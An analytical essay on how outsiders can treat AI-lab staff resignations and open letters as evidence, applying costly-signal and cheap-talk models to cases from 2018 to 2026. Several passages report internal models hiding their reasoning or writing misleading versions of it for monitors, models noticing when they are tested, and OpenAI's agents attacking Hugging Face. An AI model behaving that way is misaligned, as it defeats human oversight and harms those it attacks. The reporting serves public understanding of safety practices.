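# Staff dissent and open letters as evidence about AI developers' safety practices

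## What outsiders cannot see, and what staff can tell them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their staff have openly objected to what their employers do since at least 2018, when Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract. They have resigned publicly, signed letters, petitioned managers and talked to journalists. Staff dissent is open disagreement by an insider, meaning a current or recent employee or contractor with access to a developer's unpublished work or decisions.

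Staff dissent interests outsiders because employees may know things about the company that people outside cannot observe. A regulator, board member, investor or journalist who reads a resignation letter has to decide how much it should change their view of the company. That depends on what the writer could have seen and what else might have led the writer to send it.

### The information gap

Suppose a developer's staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities, argue about the results, and either fix the problems or accept them before the developer releases it. An outsider sees only the release and whatever the developer chose to publish about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state's governor, observed that most of what the public learns about developers' practices comes from the developers' deliberate disclosures.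 It cited an index that scored 14 large developers on public transparency in 2024. The average was 47% for information about the risks of models and 31% for information about what the developers did to reduce those risks. These scores are now two years old and rest on reports that the developers themselves submitted.

Outside evaluators can see more than other outsiders, but the developer decides how much. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees, but withheld some categories of information, including the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

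Insiders may have seen test results that were left out of the published summary, or the behaviour of models that the company has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning, or of writing a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Outsiders cannot check this because only the company can run those models.

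The history of a decision is just as hard to see from outside. A colleague may know that the plan allowed six weeks for a safety review and that managers cut it to one; the finished document need not mention it. Staff also know which objections managers heard and what became of them. In August 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and several colleagues wrote a proposal that developers should agree to avoid designs that stop people from reading a model's intermediate reasoning. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal, after OpenAI had dismissed him, that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. (OpenAI's research leaders have said that they share the aim of keeping models open to monitoring.)

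Staff can also reveal whether a developer delivers the resources it promises. In 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling future AI systems. Only people inside the company could tell whether the researchers received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the research, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

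An insider may not know all of this. Developers restrict access to their most sensitive work, and an engineer on one product may know little about the tests another team ran.

### Exit, voice and whistleblowing

The usual terms for what people do when an organisation disappoints them come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving, and voice is complaining in the hope of change. Hirschman had customers and members in mind as much as employees, but the distinction applies easily to staff. Resigning is exit, while objecting in a meeting, petitioning managers, signing an open letter, protesting, testifying to a legislature and speaking to the press are all voice.

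In practice people combine exit and voice. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes how he fought the company's Pentagon deal from the inside. He then resigned, and used voice again by publishing his account. A resignation without a stated reason is exit alone, and observers can learn little from it because people also leave for money, for a rival or for a rest. Dismissal fits the scheme badly because the employer decides that the person will leave. After OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, they used voice from outside through an open letter, while the company maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

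Hirschman also saw that exit can strengthen voice or weaken it, because the threat of leaving gives managers a reason to listen, but actual departures remove the people who would have complained most. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin relies on the threat when he argues for more pressure of this kind. He says companies fear that staff will come to think badly of them, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Wiblin is an advocate, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers.

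All of this dissent is public, or at least visible to many colleagues, whereas whistleblowing is often confidential. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as the company's board or a government office, often with some legal protection against retaliation. Bommasani and colleagues explained that this protection tends to depend on whether the report concerns a subject the law covers and whether the person follows an established procedure. Many existing whistleblower laws focus on reports of illegal conduct. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking the law, so an employee who reports the breach may have no protection.

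A confidential report can include test logs and internal messages, and the recipient can ask for more, but the public may never hear that the report exists. Anyone can read a public statement, but its author will usually have removed whatever the company treats as secret. Vagueness in an open letter is therefore only weak evidence that the signatories have nothing specific to report. Unnamed staff who talk to a journalist are an intermediate case, because the journalist can verify who they are and where they work, but readers have to rely on the journalist.

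### Cheap talk, costly signals and the likelihood ratio

Cheap talk is a statement that takes the speaker no effort or risk to make and that observers cannot check. An anonymous post that calls a developer reckless is cheap talk, and so is a developer's slogan about putting safety first. Either may be true. Cheap talk can be quite informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome; a passenger has no reason to give a taxi driver the wrong address. But developers, their staff and the public often want different outcomes, so the listener has to consider that someone with nothing to report could have said the same thing just as easily.

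A costly signal is an act from which observers can learn something because people with nothing to report would lose too much by doing it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the term in a related sense, for statements or actions whose sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses for backing down or failing to keep a promise. Its researchers wrote mainly about governments and companies, but their classification of costs is useful for individuals too. The sender bears some costs at the outset and others later, and can recover some over time. An employee who resigns in protest may lose promised shares that day, face legal or professional trouble a year later, and recover part of the loss through a well-paid new job.

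Cost matters to the observer because it changes how often the act would occur if nothing were wrong. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: how many times more probable is the act if the developer is unsafe than if it is safe? The observer starts from prior odds, which are the odds they would have given before the act, and multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% probability that a developer rushed a certain release, which is odds of 1 to 4. A senior safety researcher then resigns in protest, and the observer judges such a resignation three times as likely after a rushed release as after a careful one. The posterior odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

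Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 20 of 100 releases are rushed, and a resignation of this sort follows 30% of the rushed releases and 10% of the careful ones. Then 6 resignations follow rushed releases and 8 follow careful ones, so 43% of the resignations (6 of 14) follow a rushed release. After such a resignation, the observer should think a rushed release much more likely than before, but still somewhat less likely than a careful one, because careful releases are much more common overall.

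In the same invented example, if the researcher is a committed dissenter who would have spoken out whatever they had seen inside the company, the ratio is 1 and the probability of a rushed release stays at 20%. If nobody resigns, 14 rushed releases and 72 careful ones remain, so silence is only weak reassurance, lowering the probability to about 16%.

Such percentages are not available in real cases. An observer has to argue for a ratio, and can rarely defend anything more precise than "about 1", "perhaps 3" or "well above 10". Even a rough figure requires estimating how often people resign or sign letters at a company that has done nothing wrong, a step that is easy to leave out.

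### Fact, belief and preference

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence depends on the hypothesis being tested. The same resignation may be strong evidence that a researcher is frightened, weaker evidence that the danger is real, and no evidence about whether the company cut short a particular safety review. It therefore helps to separate three things an observer can learn from an act of dissent.

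A **fact** is something that happened or exists inside the company, such as a test score, a date, a decision or an email. Someone with access could confirm or refute it. Facts are private information in the strict sense. A precise factual claim is useful even when the speaker's motives are doubtful, because an investigator knows what to look for.

The **strength of a belief** is how sure a person is of it, for instance that AI systems will soon escape human control. A person who gives up a great deal for a belief shows that it is sincere, but not whether it rests on private information. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". But he also said he had been shaken days earlier by METR's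 account of an attack by OpenAI's agents, which anyone could read.

A **preference about policy** is what a person wants a company or government to do. In July 2026, employees of several developers urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Someone can support a slowdown while thinking their own employer is the most careful in the field, or oppose any slowdown despite knowing of a serious lapse at work. Disputes over military contracts often belong in this category too. When the contract is already public knowledge, a resignation over it may mainly show that the employee finds the work unacceptable.

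One statement can combine a fact, a belief and a preference, and the observer then has to separate them. In the statements that Mills gathered, the claim that models hid their reasoning in internal tests concerns a fact. The claim that nobody can safely release these models is a belief, and some insiders disagreed because they thought the problems were fixable. The claim that companies should stop training new models is a preference. Confirmation also has to match the claim. A few days after the article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pre-training its next model (the long first stage of training) by six weeks, as Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted. His statement confirms a delay, but it doesn't show whether models hid their reasoning.

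### Episodes of staff dissent, 2018 to December 2026

The July 2026 count comes from Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026), and the details of the 2026 Google entries come from Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

| Date | Company | Act | Number of people | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google | Letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI | More than 3,100 | Google's chief executive |
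| May 2024 | OpenAI | Jan Leike's resignation | 1 | The public, on X |
| June 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" | 13 | AI developers |
| April 2026 | Google | Petition against classified military work | About 600 | Google's leadership |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Alex Turner's resignation over the Pentagon deal | 1 | The public, in a blog post in July |
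| July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others | Open letter for a slower pace of AI development | About 1,000 | US government |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon's resignation | 1 | The public, on X |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Open letter from dismissed safety researchers | 3 | OpenAI's safety oversight groups |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind | Resignations of Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori over military contracts | 2 | The press; in Liguori's case also colleagues |
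| November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Unnamed accounts of internal debates about unreleased models | More than 24, not all of them staff | Axios |

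## How the cost of speaking turns a statement into evidence

Economists developed the theory of costly signals to explain hiring. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer can still learn about applicants from a choice they have made, such as how long to stay in education. The same reasoning applies to an insider who says that an AI developer is unsafe.

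### When a signal separates two types of people

Spence imagined two groups of workers. Members of one group each produce 1 unit of value and members of the other produce 2. In his example, education doesn't change how much anyone produces. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education belongs to the more productive group, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort, and the more productive workers one half.

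Suppose the employer asks for 1.5 units. The education then costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a productive worker 0.75, and either would gain 1 in pay. Only the productive worker has a reason to get it, so the employer's belief is correct. If the employer asked for 0.8 units, both groups would get the education, and at 2.5 units neither would. Either way, the employer would learn nothing. The employer can tell the groups apart by their education only when the requirement is between 1 and 2 units.

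Even a signal that requires a large sacrifice separates two types of people only if the sacrifice is worthwhile for one type and not for the other.

Spence's workers face different costs for the same reward. At an AI developer, speaking out may cost two engineers the same but be worth more to the one who has watched managers disregard a dangerous test result. Suppose that engineer would give up to a year's pay to be heard, and a colleague who has seen nothing alarming would give up to a month's. A protest that costs three months' pay separates the two, because only the first engineer would make it. An anonymous post doesn't, because both would be willing to write one, and neither does a protest that costs two years' pay, because both would keep quiet.

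Spence counted psychological costs as well as money and time, so the fear of a lawsuit or of losing friends at work counts too. He also pointed out that people who get an education may not think of it as signalling. Similarly, an employee who resigns only because the work has become unbearable still gives outsiders some information.

In Spence's account, an employer hires many people, sees how they perform and corrects any mistaken belief about what education means. This part of the account fits AI developers badly because outsiders who interpret staff dissent get few such corrections. Protest resignations are rare and the facts behind them often stay secret, so outsiders could be wrong about what a resignation means for years without finding out.

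### A model of one insider

Conviction comes in degrees, so dividing insiders into two types is too simple. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. An insider's conviction is the most they would give up to speak. Let c be the cost of speaking, minus any gains from it, such as attention or a job offer. The insider speaks when their conviction exceeds c.

Conviction varies from person to person, and some people worry even at careful companies or stay calm at reckless ones. Suppose conviction follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 if the developer is unsafe or 0 if it is safe. A negative value describes someone who would rather not criticise the employer even if they had nothing to lose by it.

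At a cost of 1, 84% of insiders at an unsafe developer would speak, compared with 16% at a safe one. The likelihood ratio of speaking is 84% divided by 16%, or about 5. The table gives the ratio for other costs, and its last column adds a small group of committed dissenters.

| Cost c | Share who speak if unsafe | Share who speak if safe | Likelihood ratio of speaking | Likelihood ratio of silence | Expected information, in bits | Ratio of speaking with 5% committed dissenters |
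|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 22 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 118 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 3.9 |

As the cost of speaking rises, speaking becomes much stronger evidence of danger, but silence becomes weaker evidence of safety. When speaking has no cost, an insider's silence leads the observer to multiply the odds of danger by 0.05, which almost rules danger out. At a cost of 3, the multiplier is 0.84, so silence hardly changes the odds. Staff silence is therefore weak evidence of safety at a developer that sues its critics.

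To compare the costs overall, the observer needs a measure that counts both speech and silence. A bit is the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as how a fair coin landed. Someone at even odds about a developer has exactly one bit of uncertainty. If the probability that the developer is unsafe moves to p, the uncertainty that remains is:

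−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a cost of 1, speech raises the probability from 50% to 84%, and silence lowers it to 16%. Either way, the observer's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.63, a gain of 0.37 bits. At a cost of 3, speech raises the probability to 99%, but the observer should expect the insider to speak only 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, silence lowers the probability only to 46%, so the average gain is 0.08 bits.

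The expected information is therefore greatest at a moderate cost. If the cost is very low, too many people at safe developers speak, and if it is very high, hardly anyone at an unsafe developer does. That reasoning applies more generally, but the exact peak depends on the invented numbers and on the prior odds. For an observer who starts at 20% instead of 50%, the peak moves from a cost of 1 to about 1.25.

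The model also uses the same cost of speaking for every developer, but the real cost may differ. An unsafe developer has more to hide and might punish critics more harshly. If the cost is 3 at an unsafe developer and 1 at a safe one, 16% of insiders speak at each, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from a protest. An observer who knew how harshly a particular developer treats critics could learn more from a protest, which would again be strong evidence if the known cost were 3.

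### Committed dissenters limit the evidence

Committed dissenters may have joined a company to change it, or may have opposed the whole industry for years. Suppose they make up 5% of insiders at every developer and the rest behave as before.

If 50 of every 1,000 insiders are committed dissenters, who speak regardless of what they saw, the likelihood ratios fall to about 1.9, 4.2, 7.3 and 3.9. At a cost of 2, about 525 of 1,000 insiders speak at an unsafe developer and 72 at a safe one. The ratio is 7.3, close to the highest it can reach in this version of the model. At a cost of 3, the 50 dissenters still speak at either developer, joined by about 151 others at the unsafe one and only about 1 at the safe one. The ratio is then 201 to 51, or 3.9, compared with 118 without the dissenters. The higher cost weakens the signal because it silences ordinary insiders, whose speech depends on what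 they saw, but not the committed dissenters.

Committed dissenters also limit the ratio, whatever the distribution of conviction. If 5% of insiders at a safe developer always speak, the ratio cannot exceed 100% divided by 5%, or 20, at any cost of speaking. If 1% always speak, the limit is 100, though in this model the ratio peaks just below 20, at a cost of about 2.5. Claiming that a single protest makes danger a thousand times more likely therefore implies that fewer than one insider in a thousand would have protested at a safe developer. That is hard to believe, because many people in the industry have worried about AI for a long time.

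The ratio for silence does not change, because committed dissenters are never silent. Committed loyalists, who would never criticise their employer in public, leave the ratio for speech unchanged but make silence less reassuring. If half of all insiders were committed loyalists, the ratio for silence at a cost of 1 would be 0.63 instead of 0.19.

These shares describe a workforce, but an observer usually knows something about the individual. The ratio should be near 1 for a person who gave the same warning before joining the company. Someone who used to defend the company and then gave up a career there to criticise it is much less likely to be a committed dissenter.

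### From conviction to danger

A person who speaks despite a high cost has shown conviction. In the model, that conviction is evidence of danger because an unsafe developer is assumed to raise its insiders' average conviction from 0 to 2. If the average rose only to 0.5, the likelihood ratio of speaking would be about 2.9 at a cost of 2 and 4.6 at a cost of 3, compared with 22 and 118 in the table. If conditions inside the company did not affect conviction, the ratio would be 1 whatever the cost of speaking.

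The main limit on reasoning from cost is that a speaker's conviction is evidence of danger only to the extent that it was shaped by what they saw. If their belief comes entirely from published papers, outsiders who have read the same papers learn nothing more about the company from the statement. Spence made a similar point about employment. He noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of work and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not another.

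Two resignations can therefore deserve very different weight even when both people gave up the same amount. Suppose one researcher ran a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities and became alarmed after a particular result, while an engineer on the billing system became alarmed after reading a book. Both may be right about AI, but only the researcher's alarm depended on something inside the company. People with access can still misread what they see, and in the model, if staff often misjudged test results, their conviction would differ less between safe and unsafe developers.

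### Statements that inform without a cost

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an imaginary job applicant, Sally, to explain when a listener can believe a statement that costs nothing to make. Sally knows her own ability, and the employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

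Most situations fall between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an informed sender and a listener who acts on the message, where the two want somewhat different actions. They found that the sender's message is imprecise, and in effect places the truth only within a range. Under some further assumptions, talk becomes more informative as the preferences of the two sides become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such outcomes exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.)

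In a simple version of the model, the danger at a developer is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants a response exactly as strong as the danger, and an insider always wants it 0.1 stronger. The insider can't credibly report an exact figure, because they would add 0.1 to the truth, the regulator would subtract it, and the insider would then add more.

Two words can still carry meaning, however. Suppose the insider says "minor" when the danger is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. The regulator responds with the average of each range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An insider who knows that the danger is 0.2 would like a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so they honestly say "minor". They could exaggerate only by saying "serious", which would produce too strong a response. If the insider wanted a response only 0.05 above the true danger,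 three words could carry meaning. If they wanted one 0.25 or more above it, no message could.

If a safety researcher and a manager both want a sound product, the manager may thus have reason to believe the researcher's report of a failed test, even though the researcher gives up nothing by making it. Someone who wants all AI development to stop, whatever the tests find, tells a listener with other aims very little by calling an AI system dangerous. The same statement may therefore be informative to one audience but not to another. In the model, both sides know how far their preferences differ, whereas a journalist or regulator often has to guess.

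Listeners can also make talk useless by ignoring it. If the employer ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words are careless, the employer is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin noted that this outcome is always consistent with rational behaviour, but called it absurd when the two sides want the same thing and share a language. They observed that people normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A company board that dismissed every complaint would lose information it could get without effort.

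A statement that someone can check does not need a cost to count as evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) distinguishes two traditional approaches, cheap talk and models in which the listener can verify a statement, so the speaker may withhold information but cannot lie. A claim that a safety review lasted six days and that its log is in a named folder is close to the verifiable case if an investigator can open the folder. If nobody with access will look, the claim is closer to cheap talk, however precise it sounds.

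Kartik's own model falls between these extremes. Speakers can lie, but lying hurts them, for example because an audit might expose it or because they dislike lying, and bigger lies hurt them more. Speakers who want the listener to believe in a higher number then almost always exaggerate. The listener knows this and discounts what they say, so if a speaker told the plain truth, the listener would think the problem was less serious than it was. The speakers with the highest numbers all use the strongest messages, so the listener can't tell them apart.

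If AI staff behave in the same way, people with quite different degrees of alarm may all use the word "catastrophic", so an observer should not rank warnings by how frightening they sound. But discounting the wording of every warning would be unfair to a careful speaker who chose a mild word and meant it.

When a company disputes a warning, the listener has two speakers to assess. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two speakers who know the same facts, want opposite decisions, and lose more the further they depart from the truth. In the outcomes Vaccari considers plausible, each sometimes misreports, but the truth is revealed more often when the facts are extreme, and both speakers report honestly when the facts are extreme enough. If the two reports support different decisions, at least one is false, and the listener has to weigh them by what each speaker stood to gain or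 lose.

Outsiders faced this kind of problem when OpenAI and the safety researchers it had dismissed gave conflicting reasons for the dismissals. The model gives some reason to expect that a company would find it harder to deny a gross failure than a marginal one. It fits real disputes imperfectly, because a company usually has more documents than a former employee and can choose which ones outsiders see.

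### Threats and pledges to resign

An employee may also say in advance what they will do. The threat "if you release this model, I will resign" costs nothing when the employee makes it, and someone with no intention of leaving can say it too. Cumming (2026), in *Owning What Can Quit*, studied such threats at academic journals. A publisher often owns a journal's title, while its reputation depends on editors and board members who are usually not the publisher's employees. The working paper, dated November 2026, combines a model of their disputes with data on 57 mass resignations of editors since 2015. (Cumming used Anthropic's Claude to draft parts of the model and its proofs, which he says he checked.)

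In the model, the owner wants to replace the editor to carry out a policy that benefits the owner, such as publishing more papers. The policy harms the board if the board stays. If the board leaves, it has to pay to start a new journal, but it takes part of the old journal's reputation from the owner. If both sides know all these amounts, the board would really leave, and the lost reputation is worth more than the policy, the owner gives way before anyone resigns.

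In practice, the owner may not know how much the board would lose by leaving. Protest is then cheap talk in the baseline model, because a board with too much to lose by leaving would also say it was going to leave. The owner ignores the protest and compares the gain from the policy with the expected loss from a departure. If the policy is worth 4 to the owner and the owner would lose 10 from a departure, the owner goes ahead if the probability of a departure is at most 40%.

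A public pledge to resign changes the board's own incentives, because breaking it damages the members' credibility. Suppose the board would lose 3 by staying under the new policy. It would gain 5 in reputation by leaving but lose 9 in starting a new journal, a net loss of 4, so it would stay. If it has pledged to leave and would lose a further 2 by breaking the pledge, staying means a loss of 5, and the board would rather leave. An owner who knows this, and who values the policy less than the reputation lost if the board resigns, withdraws the policy. The pledge then works at no loss to the board, which never has to resign.

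Cumming proved this result for when both sides know each other's costs. For the more realistic case where the owner is unsure, he argued only briefly that a pledge is informative because a bluffing board would suffer a penalty for breaking it. This is Spence's condition again, since the pledge has to be worth making if, and only if, the board means it. But a bluffing board faces the penalty only if the owner calls the bluff. If owners usually give way to pledges, bluffing becomes attractive and pledges become somewhat less informative, so it remains open how informative a pledge would be to an uncertain owner.

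Among other things, the model predicts that owners back down before resignations and very rarely after them, and that boards are more likely to leave and start a new journal where an outside organisation can support them. Owners had removed or replaced editors in 19 of the 57 episodes, and none of them reversed that decision after the board resigned. In the other 38 episodes, owners reversed course three times, always over individual papers. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

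A list of mass resignations also leaves out most threats to resign that succeeded. Cumming documents one success, in 2018, when Wiley agreed to an open competition for the editors' posts at the *European Law Journal* after the journal's board protested. No record shows whether the board members had pledged to resign, so the theory of pledges is almost untested even for journals.

Some of this carries over to AI developers, whose value also depends heavily on people who can leave. Cumming cites OpenAI in November 2023, when the board removed the chief executive and about 600 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft, which had said it had jobs for all of them. Within days the chief executive was back and the company had a new board. As the model predicts, the reversal came before the staff left.

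Unlike the journal's board, which acts as one in most of the model, a developer's staff disagree among themselves, and each person has to guess how many others will leave. A company can often replace a few people who leave separately. Staff may also lose pay and promised shares, while most editors do not depend on the journal for their living.

The most important difference is in what the pledge reveals. In Cumming's model, the owner doesn't know how much leaving would cost the board. An outsider judging an AI developer wants to know whether its models or practices are dangerous, and a credible pledge is only indirect evidence of that. It shows that the employee would rather leave than accept a certain decision. As with any costly act, what this implies about danger depends on why the employee feels that way. The OpenAI letter made a credible threat and showed whom the staff wanted as chief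 executive, but the threat was not evidence about the safety of any model.

The conditions that make a threat to leave powerful can also make it less informative. A rival's open offer of jobs makes leaving easier, so managers have more reason to take the threat seriously. But people with mild objections can leave easily too, so outsiders should infer less about how strongly those who threaten to leave object. An employee with no other offer has less power over the company, but a pledge they keep is stronger evidence that they meant it.

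A person could commit even earlier, before having any inside knowledge of the company. In *Signaling with Commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025) analysed senders who commit in advance to how they will act in each situation they might discover. In their main example, an organisation handles complaints and may not explain its decisions. If it cannot commit in advance, it rejects every complaint, so outsiders learn nothing from a rejection. An organisation that can commit sometimes upholds a valid complaint, provided valid complaints are neither too rare nor too common, and outsiders then know that the complaint was justified.

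An AI researcher could do the equivalent by announcing, on joining a developer, which events would make them resign. If the researcher were certain to keep the promise and able to see those events, outsiders could learn from the researcher staying as well as from a resignation. Real promises are less binding than the model assumes, and a researcher with shares and friends at the company may later persuade themselves that none of those events has happened.

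## Judging a resignation: what is claimed and what the person could know

Most resignation statements contain several claims, and the author may have seen the evidence for one of them at work and read about another in the news. An observer who accepts or rejects the whole statement is likely to get some of the claims wrong. It is safer to take them one at a time:

1. Write down each claim as a sentence that could turn out to be true or false.
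2. Sort it as an undisclosed fact, a judgement of culture, a forecast or a policy disagreement.
3. Compare it with the person's role, length of service and dates of employment.
4. Find the company's reply and any relevant documents.
5. Write down what would confirm the claim and what would refute it.

The categories in step 2 refine the earlier distinction between facts, beliefs and preferences. An undisclosed fact is one that outsiders don't know, such as a failed test that managers left out of a published report. A forecast is a belief about the future, and a policy disagreement is a clash of preferences. A judgement of culture is a general verdict on how people at the company behave, for instance that managers reward speed more than care. It needs its own category because it combines many small facts with the speaker's idea of what is normal, so two honest colleagues can attend the same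 meetings and reach opposite verdicts.

Step 3 is an access test, in which the observer asks whether the person's job would have exposed them to what they describe, whether they worked for the developer when it happened, and whether they saw it or only heard about it. A researcher who joined in May did not attend a release meeting in March, though they may have read the minutes. Someone who repeats a colleague's account may well be right, but an investigator should try to speak to the colleague.

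Inside access matters most when a departing employee makes claims about undisclosed facts, and it is not needed to disagree with a policy. Long service across several projects is a better basis for judging culture than one dramatic meeting. Unpublished results can improve a forecast, but most of the uncertainty about the future remains.

At step 4, the observer should check whether the company has answered the person's actual claim. If a former employee says that a safety review was too short, the company could answer by giving the dates of the review, but not by saying that it takes safety seriously. A refusal to comment is weak evidence, because lawyers often advise it whether or not the claim is true.

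At step 5, some claims turn out to be compatible with any outcome. They may express a sincere fear, but outsiders learn nothing new about the company from them.

### Jacob Coxon's claims

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he chose because of its reputation for safety work. His post drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

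TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted most of the post, and Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed a Turkish translation that includes his views on policy. His main claims fall into the following groups.

| Coxon's claim | Kind | Could he know it? | What would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many executives and senior researchers voice more fear in private than to the press | Undisclosed fact | Yes, from conversations at work | Accounts from other staff; an anonymous staff survey |
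| Many people at OpenAI have not taken in how much is at stake | Judgement of culture | In part, from his own colleagues there | A survey of staff in different teams |
| Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel they must win the race | Judgement of culture | In part, from four months there | Internal strategy documents; accounts from other staff |
| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power | Forecast | Nobody can, though he had seen recent progress at first hand | What models can do over the next few years |
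| Avoiding a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable | Policy disagreement | He needed no special access | Facts can inform the choice but not settle it |

Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. That verdict depends on his forecast and on his view of how a company should behave if the forecast is right. A reader who expects much slower progress could believe everything he reported about his colleagues and still reject his verdict.

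Coxon's forecast is hard to test. He told the Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. If they aren't, he will not have been wrong, because he said only that they could be. A stated probability would be more useful, because observers could compare it with other researchers' probabilities and see, over many such forecasts, whose were more accurate.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so he must have left OpenAI by about May. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, so he could not have watched OpenAI's response from the inside. The METR account that shook him was public. He knew OpenAI's culture from working there for more than two years, but only up to the spring.

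As a pretraining researcher, he worked on the stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data, so he was well placed to say that progress was not slowing down. That job doesn't necessarily include running the tests for dangerous behaviour that come before a release, or attending the meetings where managers discuss the results. Some of what he described did come from his daily work, such as his statement to Axios that models know when people are testing them and think about it. Staff who run such tests could say how often this happens, and in which models.

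### Strong evidence of belief, weak evidence of a lapse

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what came next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". According to Reporter.gr, he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

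This admission is believable because a critic who wanted to damage Anthropic would have had good reason to allege a lapse, and Coxon volunteered that he saw none. It also counts slightly in the company's favour. We can start with a 20% probability that Anthropic cut short some safety step during his four months. A pretraining researcher might have had a 30% chance of noticing such a lapse, so Coxon's honest report that he saw nothing is 70% likely if there was one and certain if there was not. That likelihood ratio of 0.7 lowers the probability of a lapse to about 15%, a small change because he could easily have missed it.

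The resignation itself barely changes that figure. Coxon's stated reasons were the race between companies, the speed of progress, and models that are becoming harder to monitor. These would have troubled him whether or not Anthropic had skipped a step, so the ratio for a lapse is close to 1.

The resignation is much stronger evidence of what he believes. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their shares vest (become their own), and he left two months short of that. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon could have worked until November, kept the shares and published the same post, so someone who only wanted attention would have had a strong reason to wait.

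The timing weakens that argument. In early September the cyberattacks were in the news and Anthropic's listing was expected in October, so Coxon would have had a smaller audience if he had waited. Still, few people would give up shares in such a company for publicity alone. Coxon also presented the loss as a reason to trust him, since he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. The loss was real even if he accepted it partly in order to be believed.

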